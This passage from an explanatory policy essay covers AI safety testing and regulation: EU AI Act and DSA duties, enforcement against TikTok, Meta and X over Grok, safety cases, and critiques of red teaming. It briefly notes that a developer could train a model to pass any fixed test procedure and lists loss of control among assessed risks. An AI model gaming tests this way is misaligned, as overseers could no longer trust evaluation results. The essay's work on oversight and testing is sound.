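Companies' general safety policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve AI companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a systematic process for identifying unknown risks, and that process is the part of a framework that matters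 most for the long tail. The scores cover only the published documents. A company may do more than it writes down, but outsiders can't credit work it hasn't published.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws require some of this work. The AI Act applies to models, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classified as a systemic risk, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't set a number of tests or define adequate coverage.

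The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that adds detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as xAI did, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, do some open-ended testing, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. The full results go to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public. Sexualized pictures of strangers are not among the four mandatory risks, so a company would have to identify that risk itself. The homework company, which builds on another company's model, would normally have no duties under Article 55.

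The DSA addresses platform-specific harm more directly. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that arise from how their services work and how people use them, both every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider the probability and severity of the risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take measures to reduce them. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, must check compliance each year. Platforms may leave sensitive details out of their public reports as long as they give regulators the complete versions.

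Auditors can reject a company's argument in these audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one such case. The pornography site Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir also found that companies now consider generative AI across all the harms they assess. Google, for example, added the risk of people turning to AI when they think about suicide. But they caution that the documents cover only how a company performs against the risks set out in the law, not whether it is keeping its users safe.

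The Commission has shown that it will judge the quality of an assessment, not just whether one exists. In November 2026 it made a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the app's feed recommends more and more of the same distressing content. The Commission faulted TikTok for not adequately assessing how its recommender system creates or worsens this risk (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The harm comes from a sequence of videos, so a reviewer checking one video at a time could miss it, much as a single-message test misses a harmful conversation.

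On December 3 the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It concluded that Meta hadn't properly assessed how likely the harm was or how severe it could be, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. It also pointed to evidence that the risk had stayed much the same across four annual reports. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024, more than two and a half years before the finding. Meta can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

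In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, plans hearings on AI safety in the new Congress. FedScoop reports that she will look into requiring more rigorous testing.

### The investigations of Grok

The events on X are the clearest test so far of the duty to assess a new feature before launch. On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's features in the EU. The investigation also covers whether X was required to send the Commission a special risk report before launching them. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened its own investigation two weeks earlier, under a law that also requires platforms to update their risk assessments before a significant change.

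The Commission's case was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the law should have helped prevent the scandal. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three risk reports had assessed Grok. If so, the Commission doesn't need to decide how much testing is enough, because there was no assessment to judge.

X could still dispute when the duty arose. Grok's image-editing features arrived in several steps during 2025. Together they made it easy to sexualize a stranger's photograph in public, but X could argue that none of them looked critical by itself. A company that adds features in small steps might never think the law requires a new assessment. Regulators could close this gap by requiring an assessment whenever a new feature can be combined with an old one to cause a harm that neither could cause alone.

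The investigation could also settle whether anyone at X or xAI tried editing strangers' photographs before the launch. In January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and these could show whether the companies missed the problem or knew about it and launched anyway.

The Canadian privacy commissioner has already concluded that xAI launched the tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner made that finding after the harm had occurred, under a privacy law that applies whether or not a company calls its product a large platform or a high-risk model.

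The EU has meanwhile banned AI nudification tools, effective in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more such rules or should enforce the ones it has. The ban can't make up for weak enforcement of the DSA, because lawmakers can ban a harm only once they know about it, while the DSA's duty to assess new features is supposed to reveal the next harm before it reaches millions of people.

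### Safety cases

Some researchers want developers to present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could help companies and governments make decisions about advanced models.

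The writer starts with a specific claim and breaks it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Suppose the homework company claims that students will get no more than ten sexualized pictures of classmates from its editor each month. It expects 1,000 attempts a month. In its tests, the editor refused 95% of such requests, which would leave 50, and a separate filter caught 90% of such pictures, which would leave five.

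The argument assumes that the filter works as well on the pictures that get past the editor as it did on the pictures in its own test. That may be false, because a photo that is too dark or unusual for the editor to recognize may also confuse the filter. If the filter caught only half of the remaining 50, students would get 25 pictures and the claim would fail. A developer that publishes two separate success rates hides this assumption. If the developer states it, an auditor can test it by sending the filter only the pictures that the editor failed to stop.

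Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can be defeated. A safety case could show how often the layers fail together. It would also list the conditions under which its argument holds, such as the current features and about 1,000 attempts a month. If attempts rose to 14,000 a month, as they might after one popular post, the company would know that its claim no longer applied.

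A safety case can also become a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had fatally undermined the safety case. A developer under pressure to launch could easily make the same mistake. The best protection is a reviewer whose job is to refute the safety case and who doesn't answer to the team that wants to launch.

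### The objection that red teaming means too little

Much of the evidence for a claim of coverage would come from red teaming, but Feffer and colleagues doubt that the term is precise enough to reassure anyone. Their 2024 review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what the company did with the results. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", which looks protective but provides little protection. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

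The objection also applies to the law. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but a developer could claim to have done some whether it assigned four employees for an afternoon or forty specialists for six months. Regulators can ask for more detail, but the public sees the same phrase in both cases.

Red teams are useful because they can follow unexpected leads, and a strict definition of red teaming would limit that. A developer could also train its model to pass any fixed procedure, as it can with a fixed benchmark. It would be better to let testers search as they like but standardize what they record. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for this purpose, to be answered before, during and after an exercise.

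GAO's report shows how such a record can be useful. GAO withheld the prompts but disclosed the number of platforms, how it chose them, the scenarios, the time limit on its findings and its reasons for not comparing the results. Those details allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to raise specific objections, and readers to judge them. If a developer announces only that its red team found no serious problems, outsiders don't have enough detail to raise specific objections.
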